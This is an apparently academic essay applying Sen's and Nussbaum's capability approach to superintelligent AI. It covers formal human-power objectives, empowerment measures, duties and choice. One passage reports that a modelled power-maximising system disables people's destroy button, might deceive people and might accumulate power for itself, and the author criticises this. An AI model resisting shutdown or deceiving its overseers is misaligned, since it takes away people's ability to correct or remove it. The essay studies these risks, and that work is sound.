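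For each person and each goal, the system first calculates *C*, the person's capability to attain that goal. *C* is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if it is out of reach. Otherwise, it is the average value of *C* over the states that might come next, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9 and Dara would certainly learn to read in two steps, her *C* for reading is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she would succeed only half the time, it is 0.405. The axioms behind *C* require, among other things, that it depend only on how likely different futures are and rise when the next states get better. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

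The next quantity, *I*, combines a person's capabilities for all possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

The sum runs over the goals, and ζ is a number above 1. Five of the axioms have a simple meaning:

- All goals count equally.
- A gain in the capability for any goal raises *I*.
- Adding an unreachable goal makes no difference.
- Reliable control is better than unreliable control.
- Power in unrelated areas adds up.

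The last of these explains the logarithm. Someone who can choose among 4 certain outcomes in one area and 8 in another can bring about 4 × 8 = 32 combinations, and log₂ 4 + log₂ 8 = 2 + 3 = 5 = log₂ 32. The unit is the bit, one choice between two certain outcomes.

The exponent ζ reflects the preference for reliability. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, or one bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them gives 4 × 0.5² = 1, or zero bits.

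A person who can attain *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power, so in this case the measure is the logarithm of Pattanaik and Xu's count. The rule that all goals count equally has much the same effect as their first axiom.

### Dividing power between people

A system that served many people could raise the total by giving a few of them enormous power. To prevent this, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's *I* into *P*:

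*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

This sum has one term for each person. The axioms require that everyone count equally, that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raise *P*, and that adding an all-powerful person leave *P* unchanged. They also require that some losses to one person be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person could offset them. Any ξ above 0 satisfies these axioms. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommended a ξ of at least 1.

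If ξ = 1 and all goals are certain, 2^(−*I*) is 1 divided by the person's number of goals. Two people with 8 goals each give a sum of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so *P* = 2. If one has 32 goals and the other has 2, the sum is 1/32 + 1/2 = 17/32, and *P* is about 0.91.

| Goals of each person | Bits of each person | Total bits | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 32 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
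| 1,024 and 2 | 10 and 1 | 11 | 0.997 |
| 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same total, but *P* is much higher for the equal pair. The last two rows show how strong this preference for equality is. If the second person has only two goals, *P* stays below 1 however many the first person gains, so four goals each is always better.

The protection for any one person is weaker in a larger group. Suppose three people have two goals each, which gives a sum of 1.5. If one of them drops to a single goal, and so has no choice left, while the other two rise to eight each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25. *P* goes up, so the system would count this as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to *k* other people who start with one bit each can justify taking someone's last bit if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting everyone this way in a population of eight billion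 would require a ξ of about 33. Nussbaum's threshold protects each person however many others would gain, but this protection depends on somebody choosing a large enough ξ.

### How such a system would behave

The system looks beyond the present by maximising a long-term quantity, *L*:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^*t* 2^(−η*P*))^ρ]

The sum runs over future times *t*, with *P* taken at each time and γ now standing for the system's own discount factor. E is the average over possible futures. The number η, which is above 0, makes steady power better than power that rises and falls. With η = 1 and no discounting, two periods with *P* = 2 give a sum of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while periods with 3 and 1 give 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625. The steady periods have the lower sum and so the higher *L*. The number ρ, also above 0, makes the system avoid uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham want the system to maximise *L* only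 "softly", taking better actions more often but not always the best one. They expect the formula to leave out something important about power, and a system that maximised *L* without restraint might exploit the omission.

Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences in small mathematical models. One is that the system would limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes with a long menu. The best number is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately a person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options. A person would pick the intended option only about 53% of the time from 19, compared with 83% from five. By the formula, 19 is still better, though many people would prefer five.

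The system would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one model, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and delay carries a small penalty. The person's capability to get the intended result is 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. The system would also make binding commitments about its future actions, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

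Some of the predictions are less welcome. In a model where people may have a pause button and a destroy button, the system usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to people. Heitzig and Potham also suggest, without proof, that it might deceive people about one another if false beliefs led them to cooperate better, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gave to anyone else. They say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable when it increases human power as *L* measures it. That seems too lenient a standard for a superintelligence. People could reasonably want to be rid of a system even if they would attain fewer goals without it, and the formula would give it a reason to stop them.

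### Influence without goals

Most earlier work on machines that empower people used a measure that does not refer to goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced this measure, "empowerment", in 2005, borrowing channel capacity from information theory. They treat a person's actions as the signal sent and the future state of the world as the signal received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions could carry to that future state. A person choosing among four buttons has 2 bits of empowerment if each button reliably produces a different result, and none if they all produce the same result.

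In such simple cases empowerment matches *I*, but empowerment doesn't account for human error. Heitzig and Potham argue that a system maximising it would offer as many options as possible and have no reason to ask for confirmation.

Empowerment can also reward influence nobody has a use for. Suppose Irena can have either a panel that switches ten lamps on and off independently or one that reliably brings her a doctor, a lawyer, a builder or a teacher. The lamps have 1,024 patterns and score 10 bits, while the second panel has four outcomes and scores 2 bits, so a system maximising empowerment would give her the lamps. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such a system can make this kind of mistake, with no limit on how large the useless influence is.

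Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This measure ignores patterns of lamps that match no goal, but it can't detect a panel whose buttons are all swapped, so that the button for the doctor always brings the lawyer. An observer could still work out what Irena wanted every time, although she never got it. In simulations of random environments, the best state by one measure was also the best by another only about half the time. They conclude that only a measure of attainment, like *I*, can guarantee that people are able to get what they pursue. They do not claim that it would be a safe objective by itself.

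### Benefit that matters

None of these measures distinguishes important goals from trivial ones. *Beneficent Intelligence*, by the philosopher Alex London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari, makes that distinction central. London and Heidari start with Sen's capability set and specify a minimum for each fundamental capability, using Nussbaum's list of ten. They define a person's real freedom as the combinations of functionings in the set that keep the person at or above every minimum.

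London and Heidari hold that an AI system may affect someone only if it meets two conditions. It must leave the person really free to achieve at least one combination of functionings. And for each life the person considered best among those previously available, it must leave them one at least as good by their own values. A system can meet both conditions without doing anyone much good, so London and Heidari also separate weak benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker that saves its owner from reaching for a phone usually provides a weak benefit. A system that provides a meaningful benefit, which they call assistance, must improve someone's fundamental capabilities or advance their considered plan of life.

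This account sometimes requires knowledge of people's goals, which Heitzig and Potham's system doesn't try to acquire. London and Heidari describe two friends talking on a subway platform. One, distracted by the conversation, steps onto a train going the wrong way, and the other pulls them off. This counts as help only because the friend knows which train the traveller wants and has no time to explain. A system that doesn't know anyone's goals could keep the doors open or announce the destination, but it would have no reason to pull anyone off.

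Heitzig and Potham avoid a list of fundamental capabilities because such a list is hard to compile and a machine would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for AI developers and ethicists. They don't intend anyone to program it into a machine, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems with automating it. The version closer to Nussbaum is therefore harder to compute. Current language models can discuss what affiliation or practical reason means, so understanding may no longer be the main obstacle, but someone would still have to set the minimum for each capability.

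### When helping one person disempowers another

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to bystanders when an AI empowers only its user. They simulated 5-by-5 grid worlds containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a changing target square. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They measured a person's empowerment by how much information the person's actual behaviour carries about the state three steps later, and counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant acting at random. The table shows how often each type of assistant disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts.

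| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had a reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Some assistants could freeze the bystander, and those trained to infer goals froze the bystander repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. Assistants trained to empower the user already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less to gain from freezing anyone.

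Under the empowerment objective, the more capable assistants, which could move any box, did damage less often than those that could move only adjacent ones, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. This is mildly encouraging for a superintelligence, which would have many more ways to help each person. But the results for the other objective show that ability alone doesn't protect people the objective leaves out.

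An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's success at reaching targets. A sum also ignores how empowerment is distributed, so 3 bits each counts the same as 5 for one person and 1 for the other. *P* would favour the trapped bystander more strongly, though it might also disadvantage the user more.

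### Trivial goals, harmful goals and close votes

*P* doesn't help when the problem is which goals a person can attain. Suppose each of the idle residents can attain 100 goals in games and entertainment and another 4 through elected councils. For simplicity, assume they can attain each goal with certainty. The superintelligence abolishes the councils and adds 1,000 goals through new games. Each resident goes from 104 attainable goals to 1,100, or from 6.7 bits to 10.1. This is a large gain in power as measured by *I*, but it would violate Nussbaum's ban on trade-offs.

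Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure is distorted when some goals have many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But the result would depend on how finely the system's model describes the world. A model that recorded every move in a game, but only whether an election took place, would still give games more weight. They also mention weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. This would reduce the weight of obscure games, but also that of reading for Dara, who is unlikely to have that goal. Equal weights at least protect her, since *C* depends on whether she would succeed if she tried, not on whether she wants to.

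The formula also counts harmful goals. Ratti and Graves give the example of the capability to become a hitman, which nobody would include in human flourishing. Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer. Murder destroys the victim's power, so the system would tend not to supply the means. This doesn't cover wrongs that leave the victim's options intact, such as secretly watching a neighbour undress. It also doesn't cover cruelty to animals, because the formula ignores their power.

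The measure can also miss the process aspect of freedom, which is whether people decide for themselves. Suppose a town votes on a dam and the result is a toss-up whatever any one resident does. With ζ = 2, the two possible outcomes add 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the sum in each resident's *I*. If the superintelligence builds the dam without a vote, they add 1² + 0² = 1. By this formula, everyone becomes more powerful when the vote is cancelled, because a certain outcome scores higher than an uncertain one. Heitzig and Potham note that one could also measure the power of groups to attain collective goals. That would help, since a majority acting together can decide about the dam, but their proposed objective doesn't include it.

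The score also depends on the system's model of people. *C* is the probability, according to that model, that a person would reach a goal. If the model is wrong, the system could report high scores for people who would in fact fail to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and sets of goals, a kind of wishful thinking. Even if a superintelligence predicted people far better than any present system does, as long as its score comes from its own model, errors that make people look more powerful than they are may raise that score.

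This is a reason to let people check the results against what happens to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring how much power the users of a deployed system retain by comparing how often people attain the goals they pursue with how often they would attain them by chance. The comparison uses records of real interactions, so it is harder to satisfy with a model that overstates people's power. But it covers only the goals people pursue, so it would overlook Dara unless someone first encouraged her to try.

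## Who would owe it: power, imperfect obligations and the AI as duty-bearer

A formula such as Heitzig and Potham's can specify what a machine should increase, but it gives no reason to think the machine owes the increase to anyone. People often explain what they owe one another by pointing to what they all gain from cooperating. A superintelligence would gain very little from cooperating with humans, since it would not need their labour and could probably make anything else they offered. If duties rested on an exchange of benefits, it would owe people none of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list.

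### Bargains need rough equals

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume accepted a similar conclusion in *Of Justice*. He imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought humans should treat such creatures gently out of kindness, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could have no rights or property that humans had to respect, and would keep their possessions only by human permission. The healthy, idle residents imagined earlier are in a similar position, since the system treats them gently but they keep what they have only as long as it allows.

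Hume also thought that justice would be pointless if nature gave everyone more than they could want, because nobody would need rules about who owns what. A superintelligence might bring about both of his conditions, human weakness and general plenty. With plenty alone, people would still need justice to settle questions such as who makes the laws and who may bring up a child. The argument from weakness is more threatening because it applies to every kind of claim.

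One of Hume's examples makes that argument hard to accept. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the people they called Indians had tempted them to see those people as such powerless creatures, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. On his theory, the Europeans' mistake seems to have been that they overestimated their advantage in power. If the advantage had been large enough, the conquest would have been cruel but not unjust. Few people today would say that the injustice of the conquest depended on how well its victims could fight back.

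Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, finds part of Hume's view in modern theories of the social contract, which derive principles of justice from an agreement people would make for mutual advantage. Rawls made this agreement fair by placing the parties behind a "veil of ignorance", where none of them knows their own position in society. But he also adopted Hume's account of when justice applies, including the assumption that the parties are roughly equal in power. The veil limits how the parties may pursue their interests while they choose principles, but it does not bring in anyone whom the assumption of equality has already left out.

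Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and others must wash, dress and feed her. She can't contribute to a bargain for mutual advantage, so contract theorists put off the question of what a society owes her until they have designed its institutions. The philosopher David Gauthier, whose contract theory starts from self-interest alone, considered it a euphemism to speak of enabling disabled people to live productive lives when the services they require exceed anything they could produce. Everyone might be in that position with a superintelligence, needing more from it than they could produce in return.

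In *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality*, a draft chapter of *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum (2005) applies the argument to whole countries. According to 2001 figures, life expectancy at birth was 79.9 years in Sweden and 34.5 in Sierra Leone. A contract for mutual advantage gives Sweden little reason to include Sierra Leone, even though its people have far more to gain from a fair arrangement.

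A contract theorist could thicken the veil of ignorance so that the parties did not know whether they were humans or a superintelligence, and they would then probably choose strong protections for humans. But a superintelligence would have no selfish reason to go behind such a veil, so the argument would rest entirely on fairness rather than mutual advantage. Nussbaum similarly argues that proposals for a single worldwide contract can't justify redistribution to poor countries without departing a long way from the contract tradition.

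She would start instead from what all human beings need for a richly human life, and base cooperation on fellowship as well as advantage. This explains well why people should care about Sesha, but it is less clear that the argument would apply to a superintelligence, which might feel no fellowship with humans and share very little of their life.

### The obligation of power

Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, offers a reason that does not depend on fellowship. He grants that mutual benefit explains a lot about why societies succeed or fail, but he considers reasoning from it ultimately prudential, even in Rawls's impartial version. He contrasts it with the obligation of power, which he finds in the *Sutta-Nipata*, an early Buddhist text. The Buddha argues there that humans have responsibilities to other animals precisely because humans are so much more powerful, and he compares this to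 a mother's responsibility for her child. In this argument, the mother should help because she can do things that make a huge difference to the child's life and that the child cannot do for itself. Her reason does not depend on having given birth to the child or on any contract, real or imaginary.

Sen draws a general argument from the example. If an action is open to an agent, and the agent judges that it would make the world more just, then the agent has reason enough to consider seriously what to do. Sen keeps this conclusion modest because many actions meet both conditions and nobody could carry out all of them.

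Hume argued that humans would owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist them, whereas Sen argues that the same inequality of power gives the stronger party a reason to act. On Sen's view, a superintelligence's enormous advantage would strengthen its obligation.

The principle also has an unpleasant history, because powerful people have often treated their power as proof that they should take charge. Colonial governments, for example, often compared the people they ruled to children. Sen's second condition weakens this argument because he counts fair processes as part of justice. Taking over people's decisions may therefore fail to make the world more just, even if it makes them healthier. A good mother also helps her child to manage without her. Humans might never catch up with a superintelligence, but they already have most of the abilities they need to run their own lives, so the comparison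 with a mother supports helping people to act for themselves much more than it supports permanent care.

A superintelligence that already ran the world would also owe people something on the more familiar ground of responsibility for harm. Pogge has argued that rich countries harm the world's poor, and do not merely fail to help them, by upholding international rules that foreseeably keep them poor. Similarly, a system that allocated land, schools and medicine could not claim to be a bystander to Dara's illiteracy, any more than a government could. The obligation of power matters most for a system that could transform people's lives but has so far left them alone.

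### The neighbours in Queens

Sen, borrowing a term from Kant, calls the duty to consider helping an imperfect obligation. A perfect obligation, such as the obligation not to torture, specifies exactly what someone must do or avoid. Sen explains the difference with the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York. As he told the story in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, many people watched the attack from their apartments and did nothing to help. He distinguishes three wrongs: Genovese lost her freedom not to be assaulted and killed, the murderer broke a perfect obligation, and the neighbours broke an imperfect obligation to consider seriously what help they could reasonably give.

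The real events were less simple than the familiar story, which came from a *New York Times* report that 38 people had looked on. In 2007 the psychologists Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins argued that the evidence did not support that story, and in 2016 the newspaper said that its report had greatly exaggerated the number of witnesses and how much they had perceived. None of the witnesses saw the whole attack. In a footnote to the 2009 version, Sen adds that one neighbour shouted at the attacker to leave Genovese alone, though he maintains that nobody called the police until long afterwards. A neighbour named Sophia Farrar went to Genovese and held her as she was dying.

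Sen's distinction still holds after these corrections, because it doesn't depend on how many people failed. But the corrected story shows how much an imperfect obligation depends on what someone knows and what others are likely to do. A person who hears a scream at night may take it for a quarrel, or assume that somebody else has already called the police. A superintelligence that monitored the street would know what was happening and whether anyone had called.

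### How much latitude would remain

Sen has several reasons for leaving imperfect obligations loosely specified. Nobody can do every good deed they have reason to do, and even thinking properly about all the world's ills would take more time than anyone has. People have to weigh one person's rights against other people's, and against concerns of their own. They must also judge how much difference they can make, what others will do and how to share the work. Much of this follows from what Sen calls a person's "limited abilities and reach".

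Suppose Dara and nineteen other people in her town each need an hour's help on the same evening, and a neighbour has two hours free. The neighbour can help only two of them, and whichever two the neighbour chooses, it would usually be unreasonable to call the choice a breach of duty. None of the twenty can say that the neighbour owed the help to them in particular. A superintelligence that could help all twenty at once can help as many people as possible only by helping everyone. If it left Dara out, she would have a personal complaint that she could not have made against the neighbour.

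For urgent needs and basic capabilities, a superintelligence's obligation would come close to a perfect one. Sen does not say this, but it follows from his reasons for leaving the obligation loose, most of which would not apply in these cases. An ordinary person who is walking alone and sees a child drowning in a shallow pond has a similarly definite obligation to help.

A superintelligence would keep some latitude for reasons other than weakness. People's freedoms would still conflict, and however powerful it was, it could not both build a dam and leave the valley dry. Some rights are also better promoted without coercion. Sen thinks that a wife's right to have a say in family decisions may be important enough to count as a human right, even in a traditionally sexist society, but that it would be foolish to arrest husbands who ignored it. He would rely on advocacy, publicity and informed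 discussion. Similarly, a superintelligence could use force to end overnight the custom that keeps Dara from speaking before the council, but that would not make force the right means.

Sharing the work would also matter because many people want to be of use to those around them, and Dara's neighbours would never have occasion to help her if the superintelligence always reached her first. This is no reason to wait when someone is being attacked, but if Dara wants to learn to read, the system might do better to find a neighbour who would enjoy teaching her, and to teach her itself only if nobody came forward.

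It is harder to say whether a superintelligence could decline to help because it had concerns of its own. A person may reasonably spend an evening with her children, or rest, while others need help. A superintelligence could claim similar latitude only if it had a life that could go well or badly for it. Even then, an agent with vast means would rarely have to sacrifice much, so it would have little choice about whether to help, though it would have a good deal of choice about how.

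### More power, more claims

Greater power would also increase the number of things people could claim. Sen holds that a freedom can be a human right only if it is important and others can promote it. A superintelligence would make the second condition much easier to meet, so even tranquillity might qualify. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen also considers freedom from fear, which is harder to classify. People who have panic attacks may have a claim to medical help even though their fear is irrational, because their suffering is real and they may be unable to end it alone. Other fears are entirely reasonable, and Sen's example is the fear that life is finite. A superintelligence that could postpone death for centuries could help with that fear too.

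The risk is that a system could make people tranquil by adjusting their brains instead of removing noise, debt and danger from their lives. Sen writes about the freedom to *achieve* tranquillity, so a right to that freedom would cover a quiet room or an effective therapy for anyone who wanted one. It would not permit the system to calm someone who had not asked for this and might have good reason to be upset.

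Sen's exclusion of tranquillity is in slight tension with another of his arguments. The political philosopher Maurice Cranston had denied that social security and paid holidays could be universal rights, because poor countries could not provide them for millions of people. Sen replied that when people cannot yet fulfil a right, they have reason to change the circumstances. If every right had to be fully achievable, even the right to life would fail, since no government can prevent every murder. One could similarly argue that people should look for ways to promote tranquillity. The difference is probably one of degree, since even a poor government can make some progress towards social security, while people can do very little about anyone else's inner calm.

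A superintelligence would erase much of that difference, so the condition of importance would have to decide most cases. It would still exclude some things. A superintelligence could easily stop a detested neighbour's calls, for example, but the calls would still be too minor a nuisance to violate anyone's human rights.

### A right against whom?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects that people proclaim universal rights to goods and services without showing who has the duty to provide them. As Sen quotes her, defenders of such rights say that a society *can* set up institutions to provide these things. O'Neill answers that it *must*, and that without the institutions "there is no right". Everyone has a duty not to assault Dara, so if someone does, she can accuse that person. But if no school, teacher or ministry has the job of teaching her to read, it is unclear who owes her lessons.

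Sen replies that O'Neill's contrast is too sharp. Even the right not to be assaulted creates imperfect obligations for bystanders, as the Genovese case illustrates, yet nobody denies that it is a right. He agrees that people need institutions to make economic and social rights effective, but he thinks the importance of those rights is a reason to build the institutions, through campaigning, new laws and public pressure. He also thinks that denying the rights ignores what moves people to do this work.

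Sen seems right that Dara's claim exists before the institution does, since otherwise nobody would wrong her by refusing to build the school. But until somebody builds it, she has no one in particular to claim her right from, and O'Neill is right that this is a serious defect.

A superintelligence that could easily teach everyone in the world to read would remove part of the defect, because Dara would know exactly whom to ask. But O'Neill's demand for institutions would still apply, since power alone does not give Dara a way to make her claim, someone other than the system to judge it, or a remedy if she wins. If the system alone decides whether it has done enough, she is not much better off than Hume's creatures, who depended on kindness. Putting every duty on one agent also means that nobody else is ready to act when it fails. Institutions would therefore matter at least as much as they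 do now, though their main task would be to hold the provider to account.

### Whether an AI can bear a duty

Some philosophers think a machine, like a river, can harm people but cannot wrong them. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems matter morally because people build purposes into them, but that they are not moral agents because they lack the mental states from which agents act. In 2021 Carissa Véliz argued that a system without feelings cannot be a moral agent because it does not really understand what it means to hurt someone. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders took a much broader view in 2004, counting a system as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own, adapts, and can do moral good or harm, whether or not it has a mind. They also distinguished accountability, which justifies correcting or removing a system, from responsibility, which justifies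 praising or blaming it.

Floridi and Sanders's conditions are too weak here, because a system could meet them without any grasp of the idea that it owed Dara something. Véliz's condition may be too strict. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that companies and other organised groups can bear responsibility if they can form judgements about what is right and act on them, and nobody supposes that a company itself feels pain. Véliz could reply that a company consists of people who do. Still, whether an agent can bear a duty seems to depend mostly on whether it can recognise a moral reason and act on it. Feelings may matter more to whether it makes sense to blame or punish the agent afterwards.

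On the other main view, the duties belong to people, and the AI is a tool for fulfilling them, as an ambulance is for a hospital. Developers decide how to train the system, its owners decide who may use it and for what, and states can regulate both. Nussbaum gives states the duty to secure the central capabilities, and they could use an AI to carry it out. OpenAI and Anthropic differ over how much to expect of the model, but either company can retrain or switch off a model that behaves badly, so the company remains answerable for the result.

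It might be impossible for anyone to redirect a superintelligence. If so, it would be pointless to say that its developers owed Dara reading lessons from it. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called an early version of this problem a "responsibility gap", in which the makers of a machine that learns may be unable to predict or control it well enough to deserve blame for what it does. But people who knowingly create such a gap are still responsible for creating it, so their duty applies earlier, while they can still decide whether to give up control.

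The two views are also compatible. In Sen's account of the Genovese case, the murderer's guilt did not excuse the neighbours, because each party had its own obligation. If Dara never learns to read, the system, its developers, her government and her neighbours may all have failed her in different ways.

Who bears the main duty depends largely on whether people can redirect the system and whether it responds to moral reasons.

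| | The system responds to moral reasons | The system does not |
|---|---|---|
| People can redirect it | The system and the people who direct it | The people who direct it |
| Nobody can redirect it | The system; its makers answer for having released it | Nobody who could now fulfil the duty; its makers answer for having released it |

Control is easier to test than responsiveness to moral reasons. Developers or a government could try to change what the system does when it has a strong reason to resist, and see whether they succeed. To test responsiveness, researchers could give the system good moral arguments in unfamiliar cases, including cases where acting on them would set back its other goals and where it believed nobody was watching. They would also need to examine its internal workings to check whether the reason it gave produced the decision. What the system says about duty is weak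 evidence, because a language model learns from human writing how people talk about duty.

These tests would not settle the matter for someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Dara could still get her lessons in three of the four cases in the table, since at least one party would have both the duty and the ability to provide them. In the fourth, a powerful system would be beyond anyone's control and indifferent to moral reasons. Its makers can prevent that only before they release it, so the most urgent duty now falls on them and on the governments that could stop them.

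## Whether offering capabilities instead of outcomes preserves choice

Suppose a superintelligence accepts that it owes people the central capabilities and sets out to provide them. Defenders of the approach can say that people would still run their own lives. An agent that provided outcomes would have to decide how each person should live, and its mistakes would seriously harm people. An agent that provides opportunities only has to make sure the good options exist, and an option nobody wants does little harm. Sen gives the example of an immigrant's freedom to keep her family's old customs. The value of that freedom is a reason to let her keep them, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep them if she would rather not. A superintelligence could fund a temple and language lessons and let her decide whether to go.

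An advantage of offering capabilities instead of outcomes is that people can choose how to live. This also answers the objection that a life imposed from outside may be worth little to the person living it. But the argument assumes that whoever supplies the options doesn't influence what people choose, and a superintelligence might.

### Rima's evening out

Sen distinguishes the process aspect of freedom, deciding for oneself, from the opportunity aspect, being able to achieve what one wants. He imagines a woman named Rima who decides, after some thought, to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to stay in and polish other people's shoes, she can't do what she wanted, and somebody else has made the decision. If they order her to go out, she does what she had planned, but Sen still counts the order as a violation of her freedom because the decision is no longer hers.

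Such an order can reduce a person's opportunities too. In a similar example from Sen, Kim wants to spend Sunday at home, and thugs threaten to punish him severely if he leaves. If we judge only by where Kim ends up, which Sen calls the "culmination outcome", he has lost nothing. Sen prefers to judge by the "comprehensive outcome", which includes how Kim came to be there. By that measure, Kim has lost the chance to change his mind and go for a walk, and the chance to stay at home by choice.

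The idea of capability can account for Kim's lack of alternatives, but Sen admits that it "cannot possibly deal adequately" with the process aspect of freedom. In his example, women tend to live longer than men when both get equal care, so someone who cared only about equalising the capability to live long would have a reason to give men more medical attention than women with the same illness. Sen thinks fairness in the process can sensibly override that reason. A superintelligence that ran hospitals by a measure of capabilities alone would miss this unfairness, and better data could lead it to neglect many more groups in the same way.

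A well-meaning superintelligence could take the place of the authorities in this example. On Thursday it predicts that Rima will want to go out on Friday, so it books the restaurant she would have picked, invites the friend she would have invited and sends a car. Nobody threatens her, and she is free to send the car away. Her opportunities may even have improved, since the restaurant might have been full if she had tried to book it herself. But she goes out without ever having decided to, simply because she didn't object.

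This hardly matters on one evening, and friends surprise each other all the time. But if the system handled fifty decisions a day for her and predicted correctly 99% of the time, it would make about 180 mistakes a year, which she would have to notice and reverse. In the other 18,000 or so cases, she would get what she would have chosen, but she would not have made the choice herself.

Some things also lose their value when another agent does them on a person's behalf. Rima's friend would value a call from her less after learning that the system had thought of it. An apology or a marriage proposal has little point if the system makes it for her, even if it accurately predicted that she would eventually make it herself.

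### Getting what one would choose

Sen also has an argument that partly supports the system. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he distinguishes getting what one would choose from controlling how it comes about. Health workers who rid a region of malaria give its residents a life they would choose, although the residents don't direct the work. Sen reasonably counts this as a gain in freedom. Clean water and air traffic control benefit people similarly. On this view, a superintelligence can increase people's freedom by acting as they would wish, even without asking them.

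But residents can't each decide whether their region has malaria, and almost nobody would choose to have it. Rima can easily decide for herself whether to go out on Friday, and another person in her position might prefer to stay in. Making a decision oneself seems to matter most when a person could do so without much trouble and when reasonable people would decide differently. As a rough rule, a superintelligence could clean the water without consulting each person but only offer to book the restaurant. When people share a decision and disagree about it, as with a dam, none of them can make it alone, and they need a political procedure.

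The philosopher G. A. Cohen, by contrast, thought Sen's talk of capability made well-being sound too athletic, because people also benefit from goods without doing anything. A baby can't feed or dress itself, but food and clothes nourish it and keep it warm just as they do an adult. Cohen coined the word "midfare" for the states that goods produce in people, because these come midway between having the goods and getting satisfaction from them. He argued that such states matter whether or not the person reached them by exercising a capability. Sen interprets this as an argument for looking at what people achieve instead of what they could achieve.

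Cohen is right about babies, and about anyone who is unconscious or has advanced dementia. It would be absurd for a superintelligence to offer a patient in a coma only the opportunity to be nourished. With other adults, his argument is a reason to look at outcomes but not to impose them. If a town has free clinics and its people keep dying of treatable illnesses, the superintelligence should suspect that something it has overlooked is keeping them from using the clinics. Cohen himself left room for choice. He held that justice requires equal access to advantage, so someone who could have had a good thing and freely turned it down has no complaint.

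### When capability theorists require the outcome

Nussbaum accepts some limits on choice. She supports compulsory schooling for children and some requirements for adults, such as the food inspection, medicine licensing and building codes that most states enforce. These are justified because few people could judge for themselves whether food, medicines and buildings are safe, and bad health or an accident can take away all of a person's other capabilities.

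Nussbaum thinks a government must treat people with dignity, not just give them the option of being treated that way. In *Frontiers of Justice* she imagines a state that gives each citizen a penny and lets them choose whether to hand it back and be treated respectfully or keep it and be humiliated. Everyone in this state has the capability to be treated with dignity, but the arrangement is grotesque. This exception does little to limit people's choices, because it restricts how the government behaves and not how citizens live. A superintelligence could accept the same restriction without interfering with anyone.

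The exception for children is more dangerous when a superintelligence applies it. Adults usually justify deciding for children on the grounds that children lack adult abilities. If being much less able than the decision-maker were enough, a superintelligence could decide for every adult too, since the gap in ability between it and a forty-year-old might be larger than the gap between a forty-year-old and a child. The justification therefore has to rest on a fixed standard of competence, which most adults meet regardless of how capable anyone else is. A mature sixteen-year-old might also meet it, and would then have a strong claim to decide for herself. Children also need practice at making decisions. Parents who want their daughter to handle money well at twenty let her waste some at ten, and a system that prevented every small mistake would bring children up badly.

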